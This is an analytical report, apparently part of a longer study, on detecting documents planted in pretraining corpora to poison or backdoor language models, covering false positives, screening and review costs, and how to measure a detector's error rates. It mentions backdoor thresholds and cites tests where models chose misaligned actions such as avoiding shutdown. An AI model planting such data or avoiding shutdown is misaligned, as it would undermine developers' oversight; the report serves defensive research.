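These experiments help estimate how much a model loses when legitimate text is deleted, because losing a page about basketball has the same effect whatever the filter was looking for. The loss seems small. The evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones, mostly trained once per setting, but the deletions were also 80 to 200 times as large as those of the worked example's detector. The experiments don't show whether anyone can find rare planted documents, because they filtered for medicine, biological weapons and AI, which are topics with their own vocabularies that a filter can learn from thousands of examples.

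### Where the false positives fall

False positives fall on text that resembles the target, and the resemblance can be shallow. The findings above are therefore less reassuring than they would be if false positives were a random sample of the corpus.

O'Brien and colleagues published a few randomly chosen documents that their filter had removed. They included a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 and the Wikipedia page of a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. Both had matched the keyword list, and the trained classifier had then failed to clear them. The researchers concluded that their false positive rates were probably high, with non-technical writing about the pandemic often removed by mistake.

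Mistakes can also cluster by website. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million web addresses, mostly pornography, that universities had used to restrict browsing. The list blocked 0.73% of a sample of 832 million pages. The developers manually checked every address that accounted for more than 4,000 blocked pages and found harmless sites among them, including blogging platforms and pop culture news sites. Fewer than 100 domains were on the list by mistake, but they accounted for a significant part of what it removed. An error rate averaged over pages would not have shown that entire sites were missing.

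Some filters' mistakes affect some groups of people more than others. C4, an early and widely used web corpus, leaves out every document that contains any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4. It includes "sex", so the filter can remove a page of health advice as easily as pornography. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), which reviews audits of such filters, reports that the C4 list is more likely to remove text that mentions marginalised identities. The list also removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language, which *Data Caricatures* (2025) found to be underrepresented and misrepresented in many newer open corpora too.

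Replacing the word list with a trained classifier doesn't solve this. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested the kind of quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favours text resembling sources such as Wikipedia, on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from more urban, better educated areas with more expensive houses. *AboutMe* (2024) tested ten filters on pages where website owners describe themselves, and found that removal rates differed by topic and by region of the world. None of these filters was designed to look at income or geography, but they learned a style of writing that correlated with both.

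A seeding detector's false positives depend on what its developer trained it to find. If the examples of seeded text are attempts to make models distrust their makers, the most similar legitimate text is criticism of AI, followed by research on how AI systems might go wrong and a good deal of science fiction. A detector trained on state propaganda will tend to flag journalists and fact-checkers, who have to repeat a false story to refute it, as well as people who sincerely hold the view the state is promoting. A detector that treats odd English as a sign of machine-made nonsense is likely to wrongly flag text written in dialect or by people using a second language.

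Nobody seems to have measured these errors on a real seeding detector, but the filter that Tice and colleagues built gives some idea of the first case. One part looked for general discussion of AI, and the other for unfriendly mentions of non-human intelligent beings, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Tice and colleagues wanted to remove all discussion of AI, so a critical essay or a robot story was a correct hit for them. For a developer looking for sabotage, nearly everything the filter flagged would be a false positive.

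The deletions changed how the model behaved. Tice and colleagues gave their models scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. On questions drawn from articles and podcasts about AI safety, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Both were tested before they were trained to follow instructions. A developer might welcome this change, but it came from removing a subject from the training text, and it did not show up in the benchmark average, which moved by a hundredth.

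An AI company that deletes criticism of AI because it looks like sabotage may also lose public trust, since it will find it hard to show that it wasn't trying to silence critics.

### How a 0.1% average can hide a 60% loss

Suppose 3 million documents in the worked corpus criticise AI or tell stories about it, and another 1.5 million report on propaganda. The detector wrongly flags 60% of the first group and 40% of the second as seeded text. The totals come from the worked corpus and detector, but the other numbers are invented.

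| Legitimate documents | Number | Wrongly flagged | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of AI and fiction about it | 3 million | 1.8 million | 60% |
| Reporting on propaganda | 1.5 million | 0.6 million | 40% |
| Everything else | 14.9955 billion | 12.6 million | 0.084% |
| Total | 15 billion | 15 million | 0.1% |

The overall false positive rate is unchanged. A developer who looked only at that rate would know that the detector keeps 99.9% of legitimate text, but not that it had removed most of what people have written against the developer's own industry.

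A detector with an average false positive rate of 0.1% can have a much higher rate on some sources. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus, according to Graf and colleagues. At the same share, the worked corpus would contain about 10 million Wikipedia pages. A detector could delete all of them, plus 5 million other documents, and still have an average false positive rate of 0.1%.

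Benchmarks are unlikely to reveal that a model is missing a subject unless one of them tests that subject. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, a model trained on filtered text learned almost nothing about one narrow field, while its general average fell by only half a point. This selective loss was intended, and it makes filtering useful as a safeguard, but a detector that removed a subject by accident would produce the same scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise factual knowledge is especially easy to remove because a model learns it from a small number of documents. If they are right, subjects that few pages cover are most at risk.

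The loss also depends on what the developer uses to replace the removed text. Tice and colleagues used a random selection of the remaining text, which restores the size of a corpus but not its balance. In the example above, 15 million randomly chosen replacements would include only about 1,200 documents from the first group, which had lost 1.8 million. In the final stage of training one of their models, O'Brien and colleagues instead used documents that the keyword list had flagged and the classifier had then cleared, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same. A developer worried about criticism of AI could likewise put back critical documents that a second check had cleared, but with 60% of the subject flagged, it would have to find about 1.8 million of them.

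## What do classifier compute and human review cost?

Running a detector over a corpus takes computing time, and having people check what it flags takes working hours. On the worked corpus, the detector needs at most a few per cent of the computing used in a large training run. Reading all 15 million flagged documents would take one person 125 years.

### The ratio of screening to training

When a classifier or a language model processes a token, it multiplies and adds numbers using its parameters. One such forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and screening takes two:

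screening / training = (2 × classifier size × tokens) / (6 × model size × tokens) = classifier size / (3 × model size)

The number of tokens cancels out, so the ratio is the same for a small corpus and a large one. Screening a corpus with a classifier of 0.4 billion parameters takes 1.9% as many operations as training a model of 6.9 billion parameters on it, and 0.13% as many as training a model of 100 billion. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those only the parameters in use count.)

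The formula applies when the developer screens exactly the text that one model trains on. Screening twice as much text as the model needs doubles the ratio, which is a good reason to run the detector after the ordinary filters. If several models train on the same screened corpus, the developer can divide the screening cost among them.

### One project's computing bill

O'Brien and colleagues published enough detail about their biological-weapons filter to check this against a real project. Their classifier, ModernBERT-Large, has about 0.4 billion parameters, and the language models they trained had 6.9 billion. Training took 8.3 operations per parameter per token instead of six, mainly because they saved memory by recomputing some intermediate results. At that rate, running the classifier over all 550 billion training tokens would have taken about 1.4% as much compute as training.

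They avoided most of this compute by running the classifier only on the 8% to 9% of documents that their keyword search flagged. The whole screening process then used 0.83% as much compute as training.

| Job | Share of training operations |
|---|---|
| Labelling examples with a large language model | 0.14% |
| Writing further examples with a large language model | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 0.02% |
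| Running the classifier on documents with listed terms | 0.25% |
| Total | 0.83% |

About 70% of the cost was for building the classifier, and that amount doesn't grow with the corpus. The keyword search filtered out more than 90% of the documents before they reached the classifier, but it reduced the classifier's work by only about 83%, probably because long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms.

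The filtering run used 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI computing). Training one model took about 15,632 GPU-hours, so filtering used 18% as much GPU time, although the classifier performed only 0.25% as many operations. At the speed the chips reached in training, the classifier's operations would have taken about 40 GPU-hours. The keyword search runs on ordinary processors, so the GPUs may have sat idle for much of the run. The formula therefore gives a minimum, and a badly organised screening run can take many times more GPU time.

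### What it costs to label billions of documents

Some projects have already run classifiers over corpora as large as the worked one, but to judge quality and subject matter rather than to look for seeding. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, trained small language models to label documents on 18 properties, such as writing quality, commercial bias and safety. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, labelled about 500 million web documents in roughly 3.5 hours on 3,936 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or about 13,800 GPU-hours. The worked corpus has 30 times as many documents, so labelling it the same way would take about 413,000 GPU-hours.

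Newer chips need less time. In a speed test by Idahl and colleagues, an H100 running the same model at reduced numerical precision took 10.3 hours per million documents. At that rate, the worked corpus would take about 155,000 GPU-hours. The test documents were about as long as those in the worked corpus, judging by how many tokens the chip processed per second.

*H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, labelling the corpus in the worked example on H100s would cost about $420,000. Even if a developer paid the H100 price for the slower A100s, the bill would be $1.1 million.

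*Essential-Web v1.0* describes a larger job with a smaller model. A labeller with 0.5 billion parameters assigned 12 categories to each of 23.6 billion documents in about 90,000 GPU-hours, on 512 of AMD's MI300X chips over about a week. The developers first used a 32-billion-parameter model, which labelled 1.4 documents per second on each chip. Switching to a model one sixty-fourth the size made the work only 3.6 times faster, because both models spent most of their time writing long answers. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times faster, and training the model to work without instructions brought the total speedup to 50 times. The small model's labels agreed with those of two leading commercial models almost as well as the large model's did.

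A seeding detector needs to produce only one score per document, so it could skip the written answer. In the same tests, replacing the answer with a direct numerical output made the small model another 2.7 times faster.

*Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) gives the lowest figures. It reports that a classifier based on a language model takes about 6,000 H100-hours to score 15 trillion tokens. The dataset's developers instead used fastText, a much simpler program that looks at words and short sequences of words. It needs no GPU and would score the same amount of text in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors. The next table scales each GPU-based method to the worked corpus and prices every GPU-hour at $2.74, whatever the chip.

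| Method | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-FineWeb's language-model classifier | 6,000 | $16,000 |
| Essential-Web's 0.5-billion-parameter labeller | 57,000 | $160,000 |
| propella-1, 4 billion parameters, on H100s | 155,000 | $420,000 |
| propella-1, 4 billion parameters, on A100s | 413,000 | $1.1 million |

Training a 100-billion-parameter model on the same corpus would take about 4.5 million H100-hours and cost about $12 million, at the speed O'Brien and colleagues' chips reached. Running the 4-billion-parameter labeller on H100s would therefore add about 3.4% to that cost. The formula gives 1.3%, but it leaves out the instructions the labeller processes with every document and the labels it writes.

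These costs cover a single pass. A developer who learned of a new kind of seeding would have to screen the corpus again, but stored embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each document's content, make repeat screening much cheaper. Varshney and colleagues computed a 1,024-number embedding for each document and trained a 73-million-parameter classifier to work from the embeddings instead of the text. It ran 50 times as fast as their 0.5-billion-parameter labeller, and they could test a new filter on tens of billions of documents within hours instead of days. At two bytes per number, embeddings for the whole worked corpus would fill about 31 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks.

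The saving came with a loss of accuracy, because each embedding covers only a document's first 512 tokens. The fast classifier matched the labels 7.5% less often on average. The gap was about 2% when classifying how quickly a document goes out of date, which usually shows in the opening paragraphs, but 17% when classifying document types in detail. The 512-token limit is a serious weakness in a seeding detector because comments usually come at the end of a page, so a planted comment on a page of average length would probably fall outside the embedded part.

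### What it takes to read 15 million flags

The detector in the worked example flags 15 million documents, which would take 250,000 hours to review at one minute each. That is 125 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year, or a month of work for 1,500 people. Reviewers would find at most 225 seeded documents, about one for every 1,100 hours of work. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the review would cost $5 million, about twelve times as much as running the 4-billion-parameter labeller on H100s over the entire corpus.

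A minute per document is also optimistic. A document of 1,000 tokens has roughly 750 words, which take most people about three minutes to read. Checking facts takes longer, and some kinds of planted content require it. For example, an article about the fictional Fort Worth Astros reads like any other baseball report, so a reviewer has to look up the team to discover that it doesn't exist.

Reviewers face the same base-rate problem as the detector. Among the flagged documents, one in 67,000 is seeded. If reviewers wrongly confirm just 1% of the legitimate ones, they confirm 150,000. Even if they also recognise all 225 seeded documents, only about one in 670 confirmed documents is seeded. For half of the confirmations to be right, reviewers could wrongly confirm no more than one in every 67,000 documents, or about one every seven months at 480 documents a day.

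### People overlook what they rarely see

A reviewer working at that pace would also see a seeded document only about once in seven months, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Professionals make such errors too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

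Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets became rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, with a very large average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that publication bias has inflated the average.

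The shift toward caution was larger in studies that told participants after every image whether they were right. Someone who keeps hearing that there was nothing to find comes to expect nothing. People who sort items into categories without such feedback can do the opposite, gradually widening their definition of a target as targets become rarer. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments with this result, although in most search tasks removing the feedback only reduced or eliminated the shift toward caution.

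Deciding whether a page is seeded is closer to sorting items into categories than to searching an image for a target, and reviewers get no prompt feedback on whether they were right. After months of finding nothing, they might therefore start to count ordinary partisan articles as seeded. If their rate of wrong confirmations rose from 1% to 2%, they would confirm another 150,000 legitimate documents as seeded.

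If reviewers instead become too cautious about removing documents, they return some of the seeded ones to the corpus. If they miss 30% of the 225 seeded documents that the detector flagged, about 68 go back. With the 25 that the detector missed, about 93 remain, whereas deleting every flagged document unread would leave only 25. The 93 might still be harmless, since 100 were too few to implant the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, but the margin is very small.

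These figures are only a rough guide to reviewing text, because the experiments used images, and targets usually appeared in 2% to 5% of them, compared with 0.0015% of the flagged documents. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when prevalence dropped further, which gives some reason to expect a worse problem in the review, but extrapolating that far is a guess.

A developer could keep reviewers alert by mixing in documents known to contain planted content. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that a similar remedy would help baggage screeners and radiologists, but that people's tendency to miss rare targets has been hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and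 these bursts also increased false alarms.

About 150,000 test documents would make up 1% of the review, but at that prevalence people in the original experiment missed 30% of the targets. Raising the share to 50% would take 15 million test documents and double the workload.

### Reviewers may disagree about what they are looking for

A reviewer of web text often has no way to confirm that an article was planted, since the same article could come from a sincere columnist or from someone who wants to influence a model. Nobody seems to have measured how well people agree about which text was planted, but several groups have measured agreement about propaganda, which poses a similar problem.

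Researchers often report agreement between two annotators as kappa, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. In *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of labelling tweets from the start of Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine. Kappa was 0.594 for labels of rhetorical technique, such as loaded language, but only 0.309 for labels of the writer's intention, such as shifting blame. The annotators mostly understood the guidelines, but often more than one intention was plausible.

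Those tweets were all propaganda, so the disagreement was over which kind. People agree much better on whether something is propaganda at all. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) had three people judge 200 whole articles and reported a kappa of 0.85 for one pair. An automatic detector agreed with each of the three at least as well, with kappas of 0.86 to 0.97.

Training and practice may help with the finer distinctions. In a trial described in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), four annotators marked propaganda techniques in six articles. Their agreement was only 0.34 on which passages to mark, and 0.31 when the technique also had to match, on a measure that tends to give lower values than kappa. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) reports that trained annotators working on a later version of the collection averaged about 0.6 on that measure.

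Even the best of these results is far from what the review requires. If half of the 200 articles were propaganda, a kappa of 0.85 means that two people disagreed on about 15 of them, or 7.5%. At that rate, they would disagree on 1.1 million of the worked detector's flags. High agreement about propaganda also doesn't mean that reviewers can recognise seeding, because both could wrongly conclude that somebody published a propaganda article to influence a model.

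A developer could make the reviewers' question easier by asking about something observable, such as whether a page belongs to a known network or contains a deliberate factual error. Reviewers would agree more often, but they would miss planted text that lacks the chosen feature.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review the flagged documents far more cheaply than people can. The 15 million documents contain about 15 billion tokens. According to *DS@GT at LongEval* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens in May 2025. At those prices, processing all the flagged text as input would cost $1,500, plus a similar amount if each request included a page of instructions.

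*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that prompting commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude, costs more, at $463 to $2,702 per million requests, or about $7,000 to $41,000 for 15 million. Those requests contained less text than an average web page, so the real bill would be higher, but probably still a small fraction of the $5 million for human reviewers. Small classifiers trained for the task cost $7 to $11 per million requests, and the commercial models did not outperform the best of them even with worked examples in their prompts.

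A model can also reason in writing before it answers. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, estimates that running a downloadable model on rented chips costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens of output if the chips are always busy. At those prices, writing 500 tokens of reasoning about every flag would cost $900 to $2,600 in total.

The evidence on accuracy is less encouraging, though it comes from small models. Stähelin and colleagues tested four models, three of which have published sizes of at most 14 billion parameters. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Without further training, and when asked directly for a broad category, the models scored between 0.38 and 0.55 on the writers' intentions. Training on 210 tweets raised the best score to 0.69. The best trained model scored 0.66 on rhetorical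 techniques.

The untrained models' mistakes resembled the false positives to expect from a seeding detector. The models often labelled a tweet as propaganda if it mentioned the war together with words such as "Nazi" or "genocide", even if it was reporting news or criticising someone else's claim. Stähelin and colleagues found that training removed most of the false alarms on neutral war reporting and left mainly the highly polarised cases.

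Today's leading models are much more capable and would presumably do better, but they would still need a false positive rate of about one in 67,000 on documents that had already fooled a detector. When GPT-5.1 checked citations in the HALLMARK benchmark, it flagged bad ones only about twice as often as good ones. If a model reviewer wrongly confirmed 1% of the flagged legitimate documents, it would produce the same 150,000 false confirmations as human reviewers with that error rate, though people could then check those in only 2,500 hours.

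Language models are cheaper than human reviewers, and if a model judges each document in a separate request, earlier documents can't affect its judgement. It won't become more cautious about flagging text after a million legitimate pages, as a person might. But a model that misreads one robot story as sabotage will probably misread thousands of similar ones.

The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the detector. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier partly on about 60,000 web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B, a large model from Meta. If a developer trained a seeding detector this way and then had its flags reviewed by the model that labelled its training data, the reviewer would tend to confirm the errors that the detector had learned from those labels.

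### Human review is the cost that binds

The computing costs of screening and training both grow with the size of the corpus, but screening's share of the total shrinks as the model gets larger. Human review hours grow with the number of flagged documents. A team of ten spending one minute on each document can check 1.2 million a year. To stay within that limit for the corpus in the worked example, the detector would need a false positive rate of 0.008%, about a twelfth of the assumed rate.

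A developer who plans to have people review flagged documents should be willing to spend much more on computing. Replacing a classifier like Ultra-FineWeb's with a 4-billion-parameter model would add about $400,000 to the cost of screening the example corpus. At $20 an hour, the same money would buy 20,000 hours of human review, enough for 1.2 million documents. The larger model would pay for itself if it removed 8% of the false flags without missing more seeded documents.

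Using language models instead of people to review flagged documents removes most of the cost, but the models' accuracy then limits the review. A developer who deletes flagged documents unread pays only for computing, but loses any harmless documents flagged by mistake.

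## How can a detector's real error rates be measured?

The calculations so far have assumed that the detector catches 90% of seeded documents and flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. A developer with a real detector has to measure these rates, usually on a test set, which is a collection of labelled documents. A useful test set needs plenty of seeded documents, so it contains a far larger share of them than any real corpus, and the detector's precision is much higher on it. If half of a test set were seeded, this detector would have a precision of 99.9%, compared with 0.0015% on the corpus in the worked example.

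### One filter, three precisions

The legitimate documents in a test set can also differ from those in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword filter for text about biological weapons on two sets. The first held academic papers, some on the topics they wanted to remove and others on general biology and other subjects. It also held versions of papers that a small language model had rewritten as articles, lectures or exams. The second added web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled.

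| | Papers and rewrites | Same, plus web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
| Other documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
| Recall | 98.02% | 98.21% |
| Precision | 58.28% | 44.02% |
| Implied false positive rate | 53% | 69% |

The last row can be calculated from the others. In the second set, a recall of 98.21% means that the filter flagged about 10,616 of the 10,809 targets. If those were 44.02% of all its flags, it raised about 24,116 flags, including 13,500 false ones, which is 69% of the 19,521 other documents.

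On the real pretraining corpus, the filter flagged 8.42% of documents, so its false positive rate there can't be higher than that. The test sets gave much higher rates because they were full of hard cases, such as general biology papers, which share much of their vocabulary with papers on dangerous viruses. Most web pages contain no virology.

The web pages in the second set were even harder, because the researchers took them from documents that the filter had already flagged. Every harmless page among them therefore counted as a false positive, and every target as a success. This matches the counts: the second set has 6,637 more harmless web pages than the first and about 6,600 more false positives. Choosing pages this way made sense for training the classifier that rechecks the filter's flags, but a developer can't use the results to estimate how often the filter flags an ordinary page.

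It also weakens the evidence on recall. O'Brien and colleagues infer from the test that the filter probably removes the vast majority of target documents. That may be true of scientific papers, but the test can't show it for web pages because it included no web pages that the filter had let through.

The same labels do give a rough estimate of the filter's precision on the corpus. Llama labeled about 75,000 flagged web pages across the project's training, validation and test data, and classified about 8,500 of them as targets. If those pages were a representative sample of flagged pages and the labels were correct, precision on the corpus was about 11%, a quarter of the figure from the second test set.

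Precision would be far lower if the targets were as rare as seeded text. Suppose only one document in a million is a target and recall stays at 98.21%. The pretraining corpus of about 410 million documents would then contain about 410 targets, and the filter would flag about 403 of them.

| Assumed false positive rate | Legitimate documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 69%, from the second test set | 284 million | 1 in 704,000 |
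| 8.42%, the share flagged in the real corpus | 34.5 million | 1 in 86,000 |

### How many legitimate documents a test needs

A better test uses legitimate documents drawn at random from the corpus itself. The number required depends on how low a false positive rate the developer wants to demonstrate. If the true rate is f, the chance that a detector flags none of n legitimate documents is:

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−fn)

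If a detector flags documents at a rate f, the chance that it flags none of n documents falls to 5% when fn is about 3. A developer who sees no flags among n documents can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| False positive rate to rule out | Legitimate documents needed, with no flags |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, as in the worked detector | 3,000 |
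| 1 in 100,000, Axelsson's target | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1.5 in 100 million, for 50% precision on the worked corpus | 200 million |

A detector's true false-positive rate has to be below the limit for it to have much chance of passing. A detector with a true rate of one in a million would have only a 5% chance of producing no false flags in 3 million documents, compared with 74% for a detector with a tenth of that rate. If there is a single false flag, the developer needs about 4.7 million documents instead of 3 million to support the same claim.

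At a minute each, verifying that 3 million documents are legitimate would take 50,000 hours and cost $1 million at $20 an hour. The developer can skip most of this work when seeding is rare. Only a flagged document can be a false positive, so reviewers need to read only the flagged ones. A few unnoticed seeded documents among the rest would hardly change the number of legitimate documents. The developer can also avoid review entirely by running the detector over the whole corpus and using the share it flags as a ceiling on the false positive rate.

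Reviewers could also measure precision by reading a random sample of flagged documents. For the detector in the worked example, they would probably find no seeded documents in a sample of 1,000. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.3% on precision, which is 200 times the actual figure. This method works only if reviewers can recognise a seeded document.

The rule of three assumes that each document has the same chance of a false flag, independently of the others. Pages from one website share templates and style, so 3 million pages from a few large sites are much weaker evidence than 3 million from all over the web.

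Even a perfect result on a large test can leave precision almost unknown. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a newborn, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps one baby in 250,000. The test was new, and none of the 13,000 babies screened before Casey had tested positive. Casey's father, who co-wrote the paper, wanted to know the chance that Casey was ill.

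With no false positives in 13,000 results, the observed false positive rate is zero, which would mean that Casey certainly had the disorder. Under the rule of three, the rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, which would make Casey's chance of having it 1.7%. To narrow the range, Smith and colleagues added a prior, an estimate of the false positive rate made before seeing the results. Their prior had an average of one in 1,000, based on their knowledge of the test and conversations with its developers. The 13,000 results lowered this average to one in 14,000, giving Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. Follow-up tests found that Casey was healthy.

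The answer depended on the prior. With more confidence in the same starting rate, the updated rate was one in 2,300, which implies a chance of about 0.9%. With a lower and less certain starting rate, it was one in 30,000, which implies about 11%.

Similarly, if a seeding detector flagged none of 3 million legitimate documents and had 90% recall, its precision on the worked corpus could still be anywhere from 1.5% to 100%.

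### Estimating prevalence from the number of flags

If a developer knows both error rates, simple algebra can turn the number of flags into an estimate of how many documents are seeded. The flags are a mixture of correct and false ones:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978:

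prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

When the target is common, the corrected estimate is close enough for most purposes even if the developer has the false positive rate wrong. Suppose 1.64% of a corpus is seeded, which is Waight and colleagues' figure for state-coordinated text in Chinese. The detector in the worked example would flag 1.57% of the documents. A developer who ignored false positives would estimate the prevalence at 1.75%, and one who thought the false positive rate was twice its true value would estimate it at 1.53%.

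On the worked corpus, the detector flags 0.1000015% of documents. Nearly all of these are false positives, so a tiny error in the assumed false positive rate ruins the estimate.

| False positive rate the developer assumes | Estimated number of seeded documents |
|---|---|
| 0.0999% | about 16,900 |
| 0.1% (correct) | 250 |
| 0.1001% | about −16,400 |

The developer would have to know the false positive rate to within 1.5 in 100 million for the error to be even as small as the quantity being estimated. Measuring it that precisely would take about 4.4 trillion legitimate documents, 300 times as many as the corpus contains. Even knowing the rate exactly wouldn't be enough, because chance variation in the number of false flags would be much larger than the 225 correct flags.

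Negative estimates also occur in medicine. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, a paper on antibody surveys, replaces them with zero, which is a possible value but no more informative than the negative one.

The estimator can be imprecise even when targets are much more common than that. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the estimate of the test's false positive rate, which is based on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

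An early Covid-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had a similar problem. It measured a prevalence of 1.5% with a test whose estimated false positive rate was 0.5%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) allows for uncertainty about the test's error rates and finds a second peak in the prevalence estimate at zero, which means every positive result might have been false. The survey's researchers gave a revised range of 0.7% to 1.8%, and other analysts gave 0.3% to 2.1%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) supports these ranges only if the true false positive rate was close to 0.5%. Santa Clara's measured prevalence was three times the false positive rate, whereas the false positive rate in the worked corpus is 60,000 times the prevalence.

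### Measuring recall with known test documents

Recall is harder to measure than the false positive rate because it requires seeded documents, and a random sample contains almost none. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, work out how many randomly chosen documents somebody would have to label:

number of labels = recall × (1 − recall) / (standard error² × prevalence)

The developer needs 36 seeded documents to measure a recall of 90% with a standard error of five percentage points. If one document in a million is seeded, the developer must label 36 million documents to find that many. In the worked corpus, the number to label is about 2.2 billion.

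Marchant and Rubinstein propose a method that picks documents likely to be informative, weights each one to correct for the uneven selection, and updates its choices after every batch of labels. In their experiments, it matched or beat the other methods in six of seven test cases. But it needs an initial estimate of where the targets are, which is hardest to get for the documents a detector misses. The detector in the worked example misses 25 targets scattered among almost 15 billion unflagged documents, or one in 600 million. If no available model can distinguish them from ordinary documents, this method won't find them either.

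The practical alternative is to seed documents deliberately. A developer makes a private copy of part of the raw crawl, adds test documents at recorded locations, runs the whole pipeline on the copy, and counts how many test documents the detector flags. If the detector catches 900 of 1,000, recall is 90%, give or take two percentage points. The copy has to stay out of training and off the web, or the test would itself seed training data.

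The test documents should be added before text extraction, as Graf and colleagues' planted comments were, so that the developer can see which ones the ordinary filters removed and which the detector caught. The people who build the detector shouldn't see the test documents, since they might tune the detector to them.

Recall measured on planted test documents applies only to the kinds of planted content the tester thought of. Suppose 900 of the test documents contain a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and 100 contain subtle false facts. If the detector catches 99% of the gibberish and 10% of the false facts, its overall recall is about 90%. If someone plants only such false facts, its recall is 10%. The overall figure depends on the tester's mixture, and nobody knows the mixture on the real web. A developer should therefore report recall separately for each kind of content tested, and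 treat it as unknown for everything else.

Testing a detector on real planted text, such as the 2,000 Poison Fountain responses that Zhang and colleagues collected, avoids the need for invented examples, but those responses all come from one source.

Artificial examples can also be too easy to detect. Arp and colleagues examined a recording of a simulated attack on a small network. Other researchers had used the recording to test a neural-network detector. That detector caught 88.2% of the attack traffic at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A simple rule based only on the number of packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6%, because the attack caused an obvious jump in traffic. A developer who measures high recall on test documents should check whether a crude rule does just as well before trusting the result.

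### Detectors that learn the wrong difference

A classifier learns whatever best separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be what its developer intended. If all the seeded examples come from a few websites and the legitimate ones come from everywhere else, it can tell them apart by recognising the websites. This is called shortcut learning. The shortcut also works on a test set made in the same way, so the test results look excellent.

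Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a well-known collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles on which many classifiers score over 99%. All of the real articles came from Reuters, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The real and fake articles also had different subject labels, so a classifier that saw only those labels sorted every test article correctly.

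Removing the labels, the Reuters name and duplicate articles lowered the F1 score of a simple word-counting classifier only from 0.994 to 0.981. After Verma also deleted the 1,000 most predictive words, the classifier still scored 0.926. It had learned to distinguish a news agency's style from a website's, and that difference was spread across the whole vocabulary.

Verma then trained classifiers on some subject labels and tested them on others. The best word-counting classifier's precision fell from 99% to 70%. Fake articles made up 12% of the new test set instead of 46%, and the false positive rate rose from about 0.6% to 5.5%. Either change alone would have left precision at roughly 95%.

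DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than the word counters on familiar subjects but much worse on new ones, where it flagged about 77% of the real articles along with nearly all of the fake ones. Its F1 on held-out articles from the training subjects was 0.9995, so its developer would have had no warning of this. On a separate collection of short political statements, none of the models ranked false claims above true ones much better than chance. The statements averaged 18 words, compared with over 400 for the articles, so the change of format may explain part of that failure.

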